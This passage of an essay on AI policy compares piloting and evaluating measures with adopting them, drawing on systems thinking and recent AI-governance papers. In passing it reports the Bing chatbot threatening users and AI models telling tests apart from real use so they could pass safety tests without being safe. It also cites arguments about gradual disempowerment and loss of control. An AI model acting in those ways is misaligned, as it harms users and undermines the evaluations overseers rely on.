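| Assumption | Adopt everything, never evaluate | Adopt everything, evaluate after a year | Pilot for a year, then adopt the good ones |
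|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | −1.0 | +1.3 | +1.4 |
| Harm continues after the program ends | −1.0 | +0.4 | +1.3 |
| Harm is ten times as large as the benefit | −10.0 | +0.4 | +1.3 |
| Harm is ten times as large and continues | −10.0 | −8.6 | +0.4 |
| A year's wait halves what good programs achieve | −1.0 | +1.3 | +0.5 |
| A year's wait halves it, and harm continues | −1.0 | +0.4 | +0.4 |

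Pilots add little in the original example, because a government can undo a mistake after a year. They are most valuable when a mistake can't be undone. If the harm is large and permanent, a full launch can be expected to do far more harm than good, even if a perfect evaluation follows, but a small pilot is still worth running. If the pilot covered more than about 14% of the full program, however, its expected harm would outweigh the later benefits of the good programs.

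These figures overstate the value of pilots because they assume that a small pilot shows what the full program would do. A small pilot often can't show that, as with India's child-labor ban. A better pilot for such a policy would cover entire towns or regions, as the French job-search experiment did.

Delay matters when it reduces what a program can achieve, as in the last two rows. A worsening problem is not by itself a reason to act quickly, because losses that will happen with or without the program don't affect the comparison.

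### When the evaluation can be wrong

Real evaluations miss most effects of ordinary size, so the government also needs a rule for inconclusive results. Suppose a trial detects only 30% of good programs and 30% of harmful ones, while 2.5% of useless programs look good by chance and another 2.5% look harmful. The expected value is +0.3 if the government keeps only the programs with a proven benefit, but −0.6 if it keeps every program without a proven harm, because it then goes on paying for hundreds of useless programs in every thousand.

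The better rule depends on how much the programs cost. If they were free, keeping every program without a proven harm would yield +1.3, compared with +0.6 for keeping only those with a proven benefit. An expensive retraining scheme should therefore need proof of benefit, while a nearly free change to a form could stay unless someone finds that it does harm.

Running costs also matter less as the stakes rise. Suppose a success gains 100 units a year and a backfire loses 100, with the same chances and the same running cost of 0.2. Adopting everything without evaluation would gain about 10 units a year on average, because successes are twice as common as backfires. When a program might prevent or cause a catastrophe, the calculation depends mostly on the ratio of successes to backfires and the relative size of each. The large share of programs that do nothing hardly affects it.

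That conclusion is only as reliable as the probabilities behind it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody has a sound basis for estimating such probabilities for AI. An insurer can count past car accidents, but forecasters' estimates of AI risk are personal judgments that often differ by orders of magnitude. It is also uncertain whether a policy, or the lack of one, would help or harm. If this is right, policymakers can use a calculation to see what a decision depends on, but not to make the decision.

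### Does complexity call for care or for speed?

Forrester wanted governments to test laws in computer models before passing them. He pointed out that companies test a new household appliance before they sell it, while legislatures try out laws on the public. In his later essay, he made the same comparison with chemical engineers, who simulate a new kind of plant and then build a small pilot version. The usual objection to his proposal was that nobody understood society well enough to model it. Forrester answered that people who know too little to build a model also know too little to design a social system by passing laws.

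Forrester used his model of a city to test four common remedies for poor districts: job creation, training, federal aid and low-cost housing. In the model, all four ranged from useless to harmful. Any improvement draws in more people until conditions are as bad as before, and low-cost housing also takes up land that employers could use. These results follow from his assumptions, so they are much weaker evidence than a trial. But most trials of training would miss the effect he described, because they don't measure who moves to the city afterwards.

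How much caution Forrester's view supports depends partly on which version one reads. In his 1971 article, Forrester wrote that programs "at times" cause the reverse of what people want, but in the abstract of another version he wrote that they "often" do. The counts of crime and school programs fit "at times" better.

A recent simulation shows what his method can offer. *Strategies for preventing and reversing polarized online discourse* (2026) tested four changes that a social media platform could make. Three prevented runaway polarization in 80% to 100% of the simulated cases. The fourth could backfire, increasing runaway polarization by 83% when it narrowed the range of acceptable opinions. But waiting also did harm. Two of the measures could reverse polarization after it had set in, but they left some "latent extremism" behind, and more of it the later they began. Real users may behave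 differently, but a platform planning to try the fourth measure would now know what to watch for.

Donella Meadows, another systems thinker, was less hopeful about prediction. She wrote in *Dancing With Systems* that systems "can't be controlled, but they can be designed and redesigned." She advised staying humble and making "feedback policies for feedback systems", meaning policies that adjust as results come in. This amounts to advice to keep learning while acting, rather than to wait.

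Complexity can even be a reason to act early. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) argue in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* that a strong measure may become harder to justify as evidence accumulates. Closing borders can stop an epidemic when officials know little about the disease, but does much less once they know a lot and the disease has spread widely. Kolt and colleagues want regulators to act on partial evidence in such cases. For example, regulators might tighten a safety standard when early tests suggest that an AI model has dangerous abilities.

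Their main argument is that the harm from delay often compounds, while the burden of acting early grows only steadily. If a harm doubles every month, it will be eight times as large when a rule arrives three months late. If the rule turns out to be unnecessary, starting it three months early adds three months of compliance.

This argument is persuasive when the early rule works and is easy to withdraw. But the harm from a bad rule can multiply too. A government that pays its citizens' incomes, for example, could use that power to weaken elections and so become harder to replace. Kolt and colleagues limit their claim to "certain cases", particularly those in which AI is closely connected to other systems and a failure could spread.

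They also want rules that can change with new information, though this makes good rules easier to repeal too. The American executive order on AI of October 2023 was easy to modify, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act is harder to amend, though officials can update some of its provisions. Kolt and colleagues note that such frameworks don't specify what information would lead to a change. They see advantages in that flexibility, but it seems more like a weakness when the aim is to end useless rules. Almost all the gain from evaluation in the invented example comes from stopping programs that don't work, and the American prison visits continued despite bad results partly because nothing required officials to stop them.

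### Who gains from waiting?

The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), by more than 100 experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. They may entrench measures that do nothing or do harm if they act too early, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that waiting is not neutral, because companies produce much of the evidence and have reasons to withhold some of it. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company never published a report on what went wrong. Casper and colleagues also compare today's calls for more evidence with those of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which used scientific uncertainty to delay regulation for years. The comparison shows that interested parties can abuse a demand for evidence, but not that the demand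 is wrong for AI. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of public comments on proposed American rules, describes a related danger called information capture, in which companies gain control of a regulator's decisions by supplying large amounts of highly technical material.

Casper and colleagues' solution is to separate two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with AI, and weak evidence can be a fair reason to postpone them. Process rules govern how developers work, for instance by requiring them to register large models, report serious incidents or let outsiders assess the risks. Weak evidence is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because they produce the missing information. In terms of expected value, a process rule imposes a small burden and has little potential for harm, and its main benefit is better decisions later.

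The distinction is useful, but a low risk of harm doesn't guarantee a benefit. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) warns that firms adapt strategically to rules and that much compliance work may change little. Casper and colleagues partly anticipate this problem. They want the public to see redacted versions of companies' documents and courts to compare companies' safety practices, so that the paperwork has consequences.

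Delay is more dangerous with disempowerment than with most social problems. The invented example assumes that after a year, the government can still read the evaluation and end a bad program. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the usual means of correcting mistakes may stop working, partly because a government with AI police and soldiers could prevent effective protest. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that the losses of control may be too subtle to notice until people have already given up their authority. If that is right, evidence could arrive too late for anyone to use it.

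But the problem may not keep getting worse. *Why do we need social singularity?* points out that people react to what they expect as well as to what has happened. Depositors who fear that a healthy bank will fail, for example, can make it fail. Fear of AI could therefore produce strong opposition long before people lost their influence. That would leave more time for pilots, unless the opposition turned into serious conflict, which would have its own dangers.

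Narayanan and Kapoor think strong restrictions on AI could backfire. Their main example is nonproliferation, which means keeping powerful AI in the hands of a few organizations, for instance through licensing or a ban on models that anyone can download. This would concentrate the market, and a flaw in one widely used model could then affect everything built on it. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, their later essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, notes that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software because criminals might use it. Officials and courts eventually lifted those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

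Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means making society better able to withstand harm through measures such as stronger cybersecurity for hospitals and protection for whistleblowers. Many of these measures would be useful whatever happens with AI, so little would be wasted if a forecast turned out to be wrong. But they concede that some of the measures they favor, including the open release of models, could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. So their program could also backfire, and the size of that risk depends on how capable AI becomes.

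Caution also does harm when it delays a beneficial technology. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) accepts that slowing change can buy valuable time, but objects to preserving current arrangements for their own sake. It gives the example of resistance to self-driving cars, which it says are safer than human drivers. A city that bans these cars while it gathers more evidence may have more deaths, though nobody will know which ones the ban caused.

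*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) takes a middle position based on the histories of consumer products, energy and the internet. It concludes that early decisions matter a great deal, and recommends flexible rules along with independent checks on companies' safety claims. Three selected cases can't show how often early rules succeed, but independent checks would be useful to people on almost every side of this debate.

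### Are youth programs a fair comparison?

Most of the best evidence on backfire comes from programs for children and young offenders. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) argues that lessons from education can carry over to AI policy because both deal with complex adaptive systems, whose parts respond to one another and to attempts to change them. These responses can cancel out a reform.

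That similarity is too general to support a rate of harm. Kolt and colleagues also list insect colonies and financial markets as complex systems, but nobody would use experiments on ants to estimate the risks of a banking law. A rate from youth programs would apply to AI policies only if the two failed in similar ways, and mostly they don't. Deviancy training requires teenagers who spend time together, whereas an AI policy can fail because a company hires lawyers to find a way around it or moves its work to another country. A counseling program can also close after a bad trial with little effect on anyone outside it, while a national AI law may change whole industries before anyone has measured its effects.

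The choice of comparison makes a large difference. The count of crime-prevention programs found more than ten significantly desirable results for every harmful one. If high-stakes AI policies had the same odds, the typical harm would have to be over ten times as large as the typical benefit for blind adoption to do more harm than good on average. On the rougher estimate that 19% of crime programs truly do some harm, the typical harm would have to be about four times as large. Microsoft's product tests had about as many bad results as good ones, so at those odds the typical harm would only have to be larger than the typical benefit. No one knows which of these ratios is closest for AI policy as a whole.

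It makes more sense to compare each measure with the most similar one that has been studied. Cash trials are a reasonable guide to how people will spend an AI dividend, and experiments on automation bias are a guide to human review. Limits on AI resemble other bans and industrial regulations, but there is no fair count of how often those backfire. The risk from such limits is therefore very uncertain, and the lack of a count doesn't justify assuming that they are as safe as mentoring or as risky as prison visits.

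Some lessons from youth programs do apply to AI laws, because they concern how people judge a program. Parents and officials approved of prison visits that probably increased crime, and children in Tennessee's pre-kindergarten program did well at first but later fell behind. Voters could similarly approve of an AI law that does nothing, and a law's early results could be misleading.

### The danger of false reassurance

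If most AI measures turn out like most social programs, the most likely way for them to fail is by having no effect. Besides wasting money, an ineffective measure can do harm if people believe it works and stop looking for a better one.

In the invented example, useless programs are seven times as common as harmful ones. If each useless program caused a loss of a seventh of a unit a year through false reassurance, the useless programs together would do as much damage as the harmful ones, in addition to their running costs. A useless program could cause that much loss over the decade by delaying a good one by less than two years.

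An ineffective program that displaces a better one has, strictly speaking, backfired, because the problem is worse than it would have been without the program. An ordinary trial would still find no effect, because the people who got the program and those who didn't would both lose the better one.

AI safeguards could also create false confidence. The *International AI Safety Report* says that AI models increasingly distinguish between tests and real use, so a model could pass a safety test without being safe. A law requiring that test could then make officials more confident without reducing the danger. Elections and oversight boards could reassure people in the same way if they survive but control very little, as in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that a cheaper way to train powerful models will eventually get around nonproliferation restrictions. They expect the damage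 to be greater if governments have relied on those restrictions and neglected other defenses.

A good safety record can also give people false confidence. Casper and colleagues point out that the space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986, and that those flights helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings.

These are arguments and single cases, so they don't show that weak measures usually crowd out strong ones. Weak measures also sometimes lead to stronger ones. For example, a modest reporting law might give officials experience, reveal problems and build support for a stronger law. Kulveit and colleagues think that even stopgap limits on AI could be important steps toward more lasting solutions.

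For most ordinary measures, a null result is probably a greater worry than a backfire, because it is more likely and harder to notice. A backfire is the greater worry for measures that could do severe and permanent harm, such as giving one government or company sole control of the most powerful AI. Officials can reduce the risk of false reassurance by stating in advance what a measure should achieve and by when, and by working on alternatives until it does. For example, a rule that companies must have a person review automated decisions could expire after three years unless the reviewers catch most of the errors planted to test them.
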